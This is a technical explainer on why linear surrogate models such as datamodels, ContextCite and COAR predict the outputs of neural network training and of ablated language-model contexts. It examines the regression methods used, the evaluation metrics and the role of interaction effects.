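# Why linear surrogate models predict the outputs of complex models so well

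## What is a linear surrogate, and why is its success surprising?

A surrogate model is a simple function that researchers fit to imitate a complicated one. They use it when the original is slow to run or too complex to analyse. They run the original on a sample of inputs, record the outputs, and fit the surrogate to these pairs. A linear surrogate, one of the simplest kinds, is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. In machine learning, the complicated function may be a trained neural network, which turns an image or a text into a prediction, or the whole process of training the network, which turns a set of examples into a model. Linear surrogates can imitate both, in several settings far more accurately than anyone had reason to expect. In the best-known case, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) fitted linear surrogates to the training of image classifiers, found that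 their predictions were accurate, and listed the reason as an open question.

### How to build one

The target function, f, is the complicated input-output map we want to approximate. We first choose a probability distribution over inputs, which determines which inputs vary and how. We then draw sample inputs from that distribution and run f on each to get its output. Next, we pick a family of simple functions and find the member g that minimizes the average of (g − f)² over the samples. This is least-squares regression, the method used to fit a straight line to a scatter plot. Finally, we test g on new inputs, because a formula with many adjustable numbers can reproduce the samples it was fitted to and still predict new ones badly.

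*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an early and influential use of this recipe on neural networks. LIME is designed to explain a single prediction of a trained classifier. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes copies with some patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum, with one term per patch, to the classifier's outputs. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²) in the fit, so closer copies count for more, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. For a text, LIME uses words instead of patches.

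The resulting formula holds near that one photograph but may not hold elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a winding decision boundary and a short straight line that follows it around one point. This kind of success is not very surprising, since many curves look straight from close up, though they concede that some targets are too non-linear even there. The result also depends on what counts as close. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such explanation methods, lists the distribution of the altered inputs among the choices that define a method's result.

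### Masks

The surrogates that need explaining take masks as input and are not limited to a small neighbourhood. A mask is a vector of zeros and ones with one entry for each part of a system, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it. Removing parts and recording the new output is called an ablation. LIME's grey patches also form a mask, but the parts belong to one input of a fixed model, and LIME's fit gives more weight to masks that remove few parts.

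In a datamodel, the surrogate of Ilyas and colleagues, the parts are training examples. Each mask selects a subset of the training data, and the datamodel predicts the output that a network trained from scratch on that subset would give on one fixed test image. A datamodel is therefore specific to one test image and describes a training procedure rather than any individual trained network. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the model fixed, and the parts are the sentences of a document that a language model reads before it answers. The target function is the probability that the model gives its original answer when some of the sentences are removed.

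The meaning of "removed" is clearer in some of these cases than in others. Ilyas and colleagues count the ease of leaving out a training example as an advantage of datamodels, since nobody quite knows how to remove a pixel from a picture. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences rather than replace them with a placeholder.

We must also choose a distribution for the masks. Ilyas and colleagues draw random subsets containing a fixed fraction α of the training set, called the subsampling fraction. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, include each example independently with probability p, which is easier to handle mathematically. When α or p is one half, a typical mask discards about half of the training examples, so these surrogates cover much more than a small neighbourhood like LIME's.

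### What a weight means

For a system with n parts and a mask m = (m₁, …, mₙ), the linear surrogate is

g(m) = θ₀ + θ₁m₁ + θ₂m₂ + … + θₙmₙ.

The constant θ₀ is the prediction with every part off, and θᵢ is the change in the prediction when part i is turned on. Adding a part therefore changes the prediction by the same amount whatever else is present, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) points out. The formula is common well beyond datamodels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the explanation method SHAP, identifies it as the form shared by six earlier methods, including LIME.

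Real systems can easily break that commitment. Suppose a model must learn two facts before it can answer a question. The output is m₁m₂, which equals 1 when both parts are on and 0 otherwise, so the first fact helps only if the second is present. Or suppose either of two near-identical photographs is enough. The output is then m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, and the second photograph adds nothing once the first is there. The product term in each formula is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects, and a linear surrogate has no term that can represent it.

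### Which output to predict

A classifier network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then normalises the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Datamodels usually predict the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. The margin is positive exactly when the network is right. Normalisation cancels in the subtraction, so the margin is also the logarithm of the correct class's probability divided by that of the most probable wrong class.

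Cohen-Wang and colleagues use "logit" in the older statistical sense, as the function log(p/(1−p)) of a probability p. The two senses refer to related but different quantities, and papers on surrogates use both. Both are useful because they can take any real value, whereas a weighted sum used to predict a probability can give values below 0 or above 1.

### Measuring the fit

The residual is the mean squared error of the best linear fit over the distribution of masks. It is in squared units of the output, so a residual of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the output varies. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target function, which is the share of the variance that the surrogate accounts for.

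In the two-facts example, the best linear fit to m₁m₂ over the four equally likely masks is −¼ + ½m₁ + ½m₂. It is off by ¼ on every mask, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of m₁m₂ is 3/16, so R² is two thirds. Even a target that is purely an interaction has a large linear component when the masks are random.

Pearson and Spearman correlation are also common, and both are less strict than R². Pearson correlation measures how close a plot of predicted against true outputs comes to a rising straight line, so making every prediction ten times larger doesn't change the score. Spearman's rank correlation measures only how closely the ranking of masks by predicted output matches their ranking by true output.

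*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, to compare data attribution methods, which score each training example by its importance to a prediction. To compute the LDS, one draws random subsets of the training data of a fixed size, trains a model on each, and records its output on a test example. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs, averaged over test examples. It treats any set of scores as a linear surrogate, even if they did not come from regression, and the surrogate's constant term and scale do not affect it.

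### Finding many weights from few samples

The training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 images, so a datamodel for it has 50,001 numbers to find. Plain least squares will happily use that freedom to fit accidents of the sample. The standard remedy is L1-regularised regression, or LASSO, which minimises

(average squared error) + λ(|θ₁| + … + |θₙ|).

The second term penalizes the size of every weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Saunshi and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples, LASSO pulls every datamodel weight towards zero by the same amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

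Fitting a surrogate with LASSO assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few parts matter much for any one output. This is reasonable for a photograph of a boat, whose classification probably doesn't depend much on most of the 50,000 training pictures. When the assumption holds, far fewer ablations are needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with 98 sentences and only 32 ablations. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit those 32 observations perfectly, and LASSO selects one with few non-zero entries.

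Sparsity and linearity are separate assumptions, though. Sparsity determines how many samples one needs to find good weights, but it doesn't affect whether the best weights predict anything. For example, the product m₁m₂ depends on only two parts but is not linear.

### The noise floor

Training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting values and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different networks with different margins on the same image. A surrogate's only input is the mask, which is the same for both runs, so it cannot predict both margins correctly.

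Write f(m) for the output of one run and f̄(m) for the average over many runs on the same subset. The expected squared error of any surrogate g then splits into two pieces:

E[(g(m) − f(m))²] = E[(g(m) − f̄(m))²] + E[(f̄(m) − f(m))²].

The second piece is the noise floor. It does not contain g, so even a perfect surrogate would have this error. The first piece is the error due to the surrogate itself, which combines the residual of the best linear fit with the error from estimating the weights on a finite sample.

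A reported R² or correlation therefore depends on whether the researchers used single runs or averages over runs as the target. If noise makes up half the variance of single runs, a perfect surrogate scores an R² of 0.5 against single runs and 1 against averages. Estimating the averages requires retraining repeatedly on the same subset. Saunshi and colleagues suggest 10 to 50 times, and Ilyas and colleagues used 100 for some of their comparisons. The problem hardly arises for masks over the context of a fixed language model, because the model assigns the same probability to the same answer each time it is given the same masked context.

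### The puzzle

With the noise removed, f̄ is a function that assigns one number to each of the 2ⁿ masks. Heidari and colleagues show that every such function has exactly one expansion into a constant, single terms mᵢ, pair terms mᵢmⱼ, triple terms and so on, with 2ⁿ coefficients in all. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, 2ⁿ has more than 15,000 digits, and there are about 1.25 billion pair terms alone. A linear surrogate keeps only the constant and the single terms, which have n + 1 coefficients in total.

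Nothing obvious about training makes the rest negligible. The network reaches its final state through at least hundreds of small adjustments. Each adjustment adds up contributions from individual examples, but each contribution depends on the network's current state, and therefore on all the examples that came before. The quantity that training minimises is also non-convex, meaning that its landscape can have many separate valleys, and a change in the data might send a run into a different one. Saunshi and colleagues remark that one would expect the outcome to be a complicated function of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had "very little justification" for assuming anything linear.

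### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The experiments support the claim that a linear surrogate fits on average over random masks. Saunshi and colleagues stress that the approximation holds only in this least-squares sense, so it can have large errors on rare masks. Suppose a system has 20 parts, each adding 1 to the output, plus a bonus of 10 when all 20 are present. Random masks that keep each part with probability one half trigger the bonus about once in a million draws. The best linear fit has an R² above 0.999, but it predicts about 20 for the full mask, where the true output is 30. People often care most about the full mask because it represents the model trained on all the data.

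Saying that the target function is itself linear, with every interaction equal to zero, is a much stronger claim than saying that a linear surrogate predicts it well on sampled masks. If the function were linear, the surrogate would be right on every mask, under any distribution. The two claims differ even for a very simple model that ignores its input and always predicts the average label of its training examples. As a function of the mask, this average is the sum of the included labels divided by their number, which is not linear. But if all the sampled subsets have the same size, the denominator is constant and a linear surrogate fits perfectly, partly because of how the subsets were sampled.

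A third claim, that the network is linear in its input, is about how the prediction changes when the photograph changes and the trained network stays fixed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes networks that are linear only in their inputs from networks that are linear only in their parameters. Linearity in the mask is separate from both. The average-label model is not linear in the mask, even though its output does not vary with the input at all. A predictor can also be linear in the mask but not in the input. Suppose it adds up the labels of its training examples, each multiplied by some measure of that example's similarity to the new input. The similarity measure can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the input, but for a given input each training example contributes a fixed amount to the sum, so the prediction is exactly linear in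 the mask.

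## How well do linear models predict the result of training a neural network?

Ilyas and colleagues tested linear datamodels on two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Functional Map of the World (FMoW) consists of satellite photographs labeled with 62 kinds of land use, and their version has 21,404 training images and 3,138 test images. FMoW is much harder to classify. Networks trained on the full training sets classified about 34% of its test images correctly, compared with 93% for CIFAR-10.

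### The procedure

They fixed a subsampling fraction α, drew a random subset containing exactly that fraction of the training set, and trained a network on it from scratch. They then recorded the network's margin on every training and test image. They could then discard the network, since fitting a datamodel requires only the mask and the margins. At α = 0.5 they did this 300,000 times for CIFAR-10 and 150,000 times for FMoW. They also trained networks at other fractions (10%, 20% and 75% for CIFAR-10), which brought the total to almost four million.

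This was feasible because the networks are small and the code is fast. A CIFAR-10 network, a nine-layer ResNet-9, took 17 seconds to train on half the data. A machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 of them in a day, so training all 300,000 would take it about a week.

The same pool of networks can be used for every target image, because the choice of training subset does not depend on the target. Ilyas and colleagues fit a separate LASSO regression for each target, with one row per network, one column per training image, and the margins on that target as the output. If the target was itself a training image, they left out the networks that had trained on it. They chose the penalty λ for each target by trying 100 values and comparing the errors on 50,000 held-back networks. For CIFAR-10, this produced 60,000 datamodels with 50,000 weights each. Standard LASSO software either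 ran out of memory or did not finish, so they wrote their own solver.

Each training image is in half of the subsets, and its presence is almost independent of which other images are present, so least squares without a penalty gives it a weight close to the average output of the networks that trained on it minus the average output of those that did not. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for an output that is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong. As the number of networks grows, the least-squares weights approach a rescaled copy of an influence estimate that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used in 2020.

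So a weight measures the average effect of adding an image to a random half of the data. The regression doesn't guarantee that this is close to the effect of removing the same image from the full training set.

### The fit on new subsets

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new subsets of the same size and trained 100 networks on each. They averaged the 100 margins on each test image, which removes most of the training noise. The Pearson correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99. A weighted sum over the mask seems to reproduce the average outcome of training almost exactly.

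They also measured the datamodels' squared error against single networks and plotted it alongside the noise floor for growing numbers of trained networks. They estimated the floor from the spread of margins among networks trained on the same subset.

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the datamodels predicted well on the subsets used to fit them and badly on new ones. Fitting them to 300,000 networks without a penalty gave a larger error than fitting them to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen one. A textbook approximation for least squares helps explain this. With d weights and m samples, the error from estimating the weights is roughly the noise variance times d/(m − d), which is one fifth of the noise variance for 50,000 weights and 300,000 networks. This error is large when the noise is strong and each weight is tiny.

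This comparison is weaker evidence for the linear form than it looks, though. A surrogate that predicts a constant for each image, with no weights, also avoids this estimation error. It would beat the unpenalised fit if the choice of subset changed the average margin by less than a fifth of the noise variance. To judge the weights, we need to know how much they improve on the constant.

### What the headline correlation shows

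The same issue affects the 0.99 correlation, which pools points from many test images. Each point pairs one test image with one held-out subset. Margins tend to be high for easy images and low for hard ones, whatever the subset. Each datamodel has its own constant, so it can match the average margin of its image without learning anything about which training images matter.

We can work out how much this helps. Let B be the variance of the average margins between images, and let W be the variance of the margin of a single image across subsets, averaged over images. If the weights account for a share R² of the variance within images, and the predictions have the right average for each image, the pooled correlation r satisfies

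r² = (B + R²·W) / (B + W).

Setting r = 0.99 gives the smallest R² within images that is compatible with the headline figure:

| B divided by W | Smallest R² within images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.48 |
| 49 | about 0 |

A correlation of 0.99 is very strong evidence of linearity if the variance of average margins between images is no larger than the variance of one image's margin between subsets. If it is 50 times as large, a surrogate that ignores the mask completely would also reach 0.99. Averaging over 100 networks is the right way to remove noise, but it also reduces the variance between subsets, which raises the ratio.

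Some evidence suggests that the ratio is well above 1. Ilyas and colleagues report that over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were either classified correctly by every network they trained or misclassified by every one. The margins of those images never crossed zero, even though the training data changed from run to run. This suggests that images differ a good deal in their typical margins, though it doesn't tell us the ratio.

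To address this worry, they plot three randomly chosen test images in separate colours in a small panel beside the main plot, and report that the strong linear relation persists within each. That is enough to reject the extreme case in which the constants produce the whole relation, but three images out of 10,000 can't show how the quality of the fit varies, or whether some kinds of image have poor datamodels. The error curve is better in this respect because it measures each squared error within one image, so an image's average margin gives no advantage. Turning the curve into an R² also requires the error from predicting with the constant alone.

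Later work on data attribution mostly uses the linear datamodeling score of Park and colleagues. This score avoids the problem because it averages correlations computed separately for each test example, so differences between examples cannot raise it.

### Removing chosen images

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a more demanding test that did not use random subsets. They removed from the full training set a group of images chosen for their likely effect on one target, retrained, and measured how much the target's margin changed. The datamodel's prediction for this change is the sum of the removed images' weights. The constant and the target's average margin both cancel, so the objection to the pooled correlation does not apply here.

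These training sets are very unlike the ones used to fit the datamodels. The CIFAR-10 datamodels were fitted to subsets of 25,000 images, while the new training sets had between 48,720 and 49,990. The removed groups were also far from random. A random half of the data has about a one in a thousand chance of lacking ten particular images, so perhaps 300 of the 300,000 subsets lacked all ten. For 20 particular images the chance is about one in a million, so probably no subset lacked all 20, and almost certainly none lacked any of the larger groups.

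They used 300 test images from CIFAR-10, 30 from each class, and 100 from FMoW. They removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, chosen in five ways. Two methods used the datamodel and removed the images with the most positive or the most negative weights. The other three ranked training images without a datamodel. One used distance in a trained network's internal representation, and the other two, influence functions and TracIn, estimate an example's effect from the gradients of trained networks. For each removal, they trained 20 networks, or ten for the CIFAR-10 groups chosen without a datamodel, and averaged the margins. They then subtracted this average from the average for the full training set, which for CIFAR-10 came from 10,000 networks.

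The predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for FMoW, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.94. The FMoW predictions came from datamodels fitted at α = 0.75. Datamodels fitted at other fractions also gave strong correlations but were better or worse at particular kinds of removal.

Pooling still helps the correlation here, in a different way. The groups varied in size by a factor of 128, and any sensible method would predict that removing 1,280 supportive images does more damage than removing ten. Some groups were also chosen to lower the margin and others to raise it. Ilyas and colleagues report that the correlations were even higher within each way of choosing the groups, which addresses the concern about selection but not the one about size. An appendix plots five targets separately, and for each, the predicted change closely followed the actual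 change as the group grew, although this again compares groups of different sizes.

The comparison between methods does not depend on group size. When groups of equal size were removed, removing the images with the largest datamodel weights lowered the margin much more than removing those picked by representation distance, influence functions or TracIn. The weights therefore contain information about individual images that the other rankings lack.

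Ilyas and colleagues also went looking for removals that would break the predictions:

- They removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set. The predictions became less precise, but the overall correlation remained high.
- They removed up to 2,560 images with a weight of exactly zero. The margin barely moved, as predicted.
- They removed groups that TracIn or influence functions rated as harmful to the target. The correlation fell but was still high, for changes that were much smaller overall.
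- They retrained with a different network, a ResNet-18, and kept the weights fitted to ResNet-9. The predictions got somewhat worse but did not collapse.

The result for images with zero weight is perhaps the most informative. LASSO sets an image's weight to zero when the image has little average effect in random halves of the data. If many of these images mattered in combination, removing thousands of them at once should have had a noticeable effect. But the removed images were chosen at random from those with zero weight, so the test could easily have missed a few small groups with strong joint effects.

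Removing whole groups can also hide interactions. If either of two near-identical photographs is enough, the output is m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, and the best linear fit over random masks is ¼ + ½m₁ + ½m₂. Removing one photograph from the full set doesn't change the output, but the fit predicts a drop of ½. Removing both lowers the output by 1, as the fit predicts. Similarly, in the two-facts example, m₁m₂, removing one fact lowers the output by 1 where the fit predicts ½, and removing both lowers it by 1, as predicted.

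In both cases the surrogate correctly predicts the effect of the pair but not of either part alone. Datamodel weights tend to be large for images that resemble the target, so a group of high-weight images may well contain both members of many near-duplicate pairs. In that case, the removal test makes the linear surrogate look more accurate than a test on single images would. Single-image tests would be hard to run because the effect of one image is usually small compared with the noise of training.

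The last qualification is that correlation ignores scale, so it does not test whether the predicted changes are the right size. This is harmless for many purposes, but the claim that training is approximately additive is partly about the size of the changes, so a correlation of 0.96 supports only part of it.

### The search for brittle predictions

The removal test led to the finding that a prediction can depend on surprisingly few training images. Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify the test image on average, meaning that the average margin falls below zero. Finding the data support exactly would require trying every possible set of training images.

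A linear surrogate makes the search trivial, because the k training images whose removal lowers the predicted margin most are those with the k largest weights. For each of 300 test images, they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images, and trained 20 networks for each number removed. They then fitted a decreasing curve to the margins and found the k at which it crossed zero.

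Their first estimates were slightly too small. When they removed the estimated number of images and retrained, only 67% of the targets were misclassified on average. Removing 20% more images raised the share to 92%, so they added this margin to all their estimates.

In their introduction, Ilyas and colleagues state that for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images is enough to flip the prediction. In their results, they put the number at 250 or fewer. They describe both as 0.4% of the training set, which is correct for 200, but 250 would be 0.5%. The 20% safety margin might account for the difference, since it would raise 200 to 240, but they do not explain it. In the conference version, they give 200 images as 4% of the training set, which looks like a misprint for 0.4%.

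Both numbers are small, and a fifth of the test images had much smaller support: removing fewer than 40 training images flipped the prediction. The best rival ranking needed over 600 removals to flip the same share. When the chosen images are mislabeled instead of removed, 35 per test image are enough to flip the predictions for half of the test set.

Retraining confirmed the outcome for each image separately, which makes this stronger evidence about linearity than the correlations. But it is weaker in another respect, because the search uses only the order of the weights, and the number of images to remove is found by retraining. Ilyas and colleagues also tried estimating that number by adding up the largest weights until the sum exceeded the target's average margin. These estimates correlated highly with the ones from retraining, which suggests that the sizes of the weights are informative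 too.

The results are also upper bounds, because a search guided by a linear surrogate would tend to miss any smaller group whose members matter only in combination.

### The question they left open

Near the end of the paper, under the heading "Understanding linearity", Ilyas and colleagues call linearity the key simplifying assumption of their method. They had little reason to assume it except that it makes the weights easy to estimate, and they describe why it succeeds as "an interesting open question".

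They suggest only that an answer may require a better understanding of training dynamics and of implicit bias in overparameterised networks. Training dynamics are the path the network's parameters take from their starting values to their final ones. An overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so many different parameter settings would fit equally well. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to end up at some of those settings rather than others, even though the objective does not favour them. Presumably they think this tendency might make the outcome vary more regularly with the data than one would expect from a non-convex objective, but they do not develop an argument.

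Ilyas and colleagues stress that the relation between predictions and outcomes remained tight and linear for the chosen removals as well as for random subsets. An explanation that covers only the average error over random halves of the data would account for the result on random subsets but not the result on chosen removals. The researchers did not expect the agreement to be universal. They attribute the remaining errors partly to having trained too few networks and partly to the possibility that the true function isn't linear, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

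### What later attribution methods assume

Researchers who study data attribution in language models have largely kept the additive form, mainly because the alternative takes too much compute. Nobody can retrain a large language model 300,000 times. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the effect of removing any group of training examples is approximately the sum of one fixed number per example. It argues that most existing methods, whether based on gradients or on similarity between representations, make the same assumption without stating it.

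STRIDE replaces retraining with small add-ons to a trained model. Dagli and colleagues train one add-on for each of many overlapping subsets of the training data. Each add-on shifts the model's output scores and is trained to improve predictions on texts in its subset while leaving other predictions nearly unchanged. They measure how much each add-on changes the model's error on a test text, then use LASSO to fit these changes with one weight per training example.

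Additivity enters this procedure as a training target as well as an assumption. Part of the objective penalises the add-ons when their effects do not fit a weighted sum. Dagli and colleagues tested the importance of this part by leaving it out, and measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) against models that had really been retrained on subsets of the data. The language models had between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters:

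| Model size | LDS with the additivity penalty | LDS without it |
|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 0.158 | 0.096 |
| 537 million | 0.179 | 0.108 |
| 897 million | 0.160 | 0.086 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.167 | 0.092 |

The penalty clearly helps, and with it STRIDE scored highest of the methods compared at every size. But the penalty is designed to make the add-ons' effects additive, so their additivity is not evidence about training itself.

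The final regression can't test the assumption either; only retraining on other subsets can reveal a failure. The regression fits one weight per training example to one measurement per subset, and the largest setting had about 11.4 million examples but only 1,000 subsets. With so many more weights than measurements, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the measurements exactly, however strongly the examples interact.

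The LDS does use such retraining, but a score of 0.17 is hard to interpret. It could be low because examples interact, because the add-ons imitate retraining poorly, or because the retrained models are noisy. In their mathematical appendix, Dagli and colleagues combine non-additivity and the add-ons' imperfection into a single error term. They still write that the additive assumption "holds robustly" in ordinary pre-training and instruction tuning, and may fail under extreme changes of data or for some kinds of memorisation. Their scores do not establish the first claim. On instruction-tuning data, the LDS ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, and the highest value comes from a test with only five subsets.

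The original datamodels have an advantage here, despite the compute they require. Ilyas and colleagues fitted the weights directly to the outputs of retrained networks, had several times as many networks as weights, and could estimate the noise by retraining on the same subset. Training more networks would then shrink the error in the weights and leave mainly the error from interactions.

The LDS favours additive methods because it only adds up scores for single examples, so a method that models interactions has no way to express them. Dagli and colleagues cite Simfluence, a simulator of training runs that Kelvin Guu and colleagues published in 2023, as an approach that captures non-additive effects, but they note that such approaches usually need many training runs on different subsets, which STRIDE is meant to avoid.

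## Does it also work for context, model components and training tasks?

Datamodels switch training examples on and off, so every mask requires a new training run. Researchers have also fitted this kind of weighted sum to the text a language model reads, the parts of a trained network, the set of tasks a network learns together, and the recorded data a controller relies on. Masking text or parts of a trained network requires no retraining, so these two cases help test explanations of why datamodels work.

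### Sentences in a language model's context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete each sentence of a document with probability one half and record the log-odds the language model assigns to its original answer. They do this 32 to 256 times and fit a LASSO regression to the results. If the answer has several sentences, they fit a separate surrogate for each one, using the same ablations.

In one example with 98 sentences of context and 32 ablations, Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answers a question about the weather in Antarctica. Two of the sentences account for most of the answer's probability. In a plot of predicted against true log-odds, the points form four clusters, one for each combination of these two sentences being present or absent. Each combination occurs in about a quarter of random ablations, or about eight of the 32.

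This is why so few ablations are enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a general result for sparse regression, in which the number of samples (here, ablations) needed grows like k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. Doubling the length of a document therefore requires only slightly more ablations, if the answer still depends on only a few sentences.

The four clusters also give a direct test of linearity. Write F(1,1) for the average log-odds with both sentences present, F(1,0) for the average with only the first, and so on. The two effects add up exactly if

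F(1,1) − F(0,1) = F(1,0) − F(0,0),

so that the first sentence contributes the same amount with or without the second. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that removing both sentences has close to the sum of the separate effects. This is not a severe test, though. The surrogate has a constant and two weights to match four averages, so only one number could have gone wrong.

Their broader test used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. The average context ranged from 32 sentences for news articles to 166 for Wikipedia articles. They plot the scores and describe them as high for every dataset and model. With 32 ablations, the surrogate matched or beat all the rival methods, which were based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, or removing one sentence at a time, and more ablations improved it further. A smaller test on the 70-billion-parameter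 version of Llama-3 also favoured the surrogate.

One of the datasets, Hotpot QA, should be hard for an additive formula because its questions require facts from several documents, as in the two-facts example m₁m₂. But a high LDS does not rule out such interactions, since the best linear fit to m₁m₂ over random masks still has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true values.

The fit is worse for smaller parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ablated single words instead of sentences on DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, and got lower scores. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words, which makes the weights harder to estimate, or that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which makes even the best linear fit worse. Running many more ablations would help distinguish these explanations, because it would reduce only the first problem.

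Some interactions arise because deleting text changes the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

### What later work on context did with the linear form

Later methods have mostly focused on leave-one-out effects, the change in the output when one part is removed from the full context. AttriBoT (Fengyuan Liu, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, 2025) reduces the computation needed to measure these effects by reusing stored computation, working through the context hierarchically, and replacing the original model with one that takes less compute to run. SelfCite (Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses context ablations as a reward signal to improve a language model's citations. Leave-one-out effects measure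 single removals, so they don't test whether the effects of several removals add up.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) also estimate leave-one-out effects, but without a linear surrogate. They argue that existing methods, including surrogates, have no guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of context interact.

Liaw and colleagues replace each on-off switch with a continuous weight. The weight wᵢ is 0 when part i is fully present and 1 when it is fully removed, and values in between reduce the model's attention to it. The output is then a smooth function of the weights and has a Taylor expansion around the full prompt. They assume that this function is stable, which roughly means that for every positive number B, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of degree r is at most C/Bʳ, where C may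 depend on B but not on r or the length of the prompt.

Under this assumption, their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out effect to within an error proportional to ε. The number of model evaluations grows like √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

Stability makes the high-degree terms shrink, but it is much weaker evidence that a linear surrogate will work for random masks than for single removals. Removing k parts gives a weight vector of length √k, so the degree-r term can be as large as (√k)ʳ times the size of its coefficients. This factor is 1 for a single removal, but 7ʳ when half of 98 sentences are removed. In that case, the coefficients would have to shrink by more than a factor of seven per degree before the bound became useful.

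The experimental evidence for stability is also thin. Liaw and colleagues, who call their experiments "extremely minimal", used one prompt with 12 paragraphs and a model with about a billion parameters. Only one paragraph contained the answer, and they kept it in place while they measured the coefficients for the other 11. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four degrees, as expected if stability holds, but this result covers only paragraphs that were irrelevant to the question.

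### Parts of a trained network

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) keeps the input fixed and switches off parts of the network. Its method is called COAR, for "component attribution via regression". In an image classifier, a part may be a convolutional filter, a small set of weights that the network applies across the whole image to detect a pattern. COAR switches off a filter by setting its weights to zero. It uses least squares without a penalty to fit a surrogate that predicts the margin on one image.

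They tested three image classifiers:

- a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,306 filters, of which they ablated 10% at a time, using 50,000 random masks
- a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 22,720 filters, 5% ablated and 100,000 masks
- a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with 82,944 parts (rows of weight matrices), 5% ablated and 200,000 masks.

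On new masks, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true margins averaged 0.74 for the ResNet-18 and 0.65 for the ResNet-50. Shah and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each image before averaging, so differences between easy and hard images can't inflate it. Those differences can inflate the headline figure for datamodels. They fitted the ResNet-18 surrogates with 10% of the filters ablated, and when they ablated 12.5% and 15% without refitting, the average correlation fell only to 0.70 and 0.68. COAR also beat the rival methods on the vision transformer, and Shah and colleagues report predictive surrogates for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

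Correlations of 0.74 and 0.65 are useful but far from perfect, since they mean that the surrogate accounts for about 55% and 42% of the variance. The rest comes from interactions and from the error in estimating thousands of weights from a limited sample. Training noise doesn't contribute, because the network never changes.

We can roughly separate estimation error from non-linearity with the same approximation as for datamodels, d/(m − d) for d weights and m samples, but with the non-linear part of the margin as the noise. The estimation error is about 5% of the non-linear variance for the ResNet-18 and 29% for the ResNet-50. If we assume every image has the average correlation, the best possible linear fit would have an R² of about 0.57 for the ResNet-18 and 0.53 for the ResNet-50. By this estimate, interactions account for almost half of the variance in both networks.

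A shortfall this large more likely comes from joint effects of many filters than from simple pairs like m₁m₂. When masks keep 95% of the parts, the best linear fit to m₁m₂ has an R² of 0.97. The best linear fit to an effect that requires 24 particular filters to be present together would have an R² of 0.52.

A comparison with leave-one-out gives more direct evidence of interactions. Shah and colleagues ablated each filter of the ResNet-50 on its own and used the resulting changes in the margin as weights. These measurements contain no sampling error, so if the margin were exactly additive, they would predict it perfectly under every mask. Under random masks, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual margins, about half that of COAR.

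A filter's effect in the intact network poorly predicts its effect when 5% of the other filters are missing. The regression predicts better because it estimates each filter's average effect over the kinds of masks it will be tested on.

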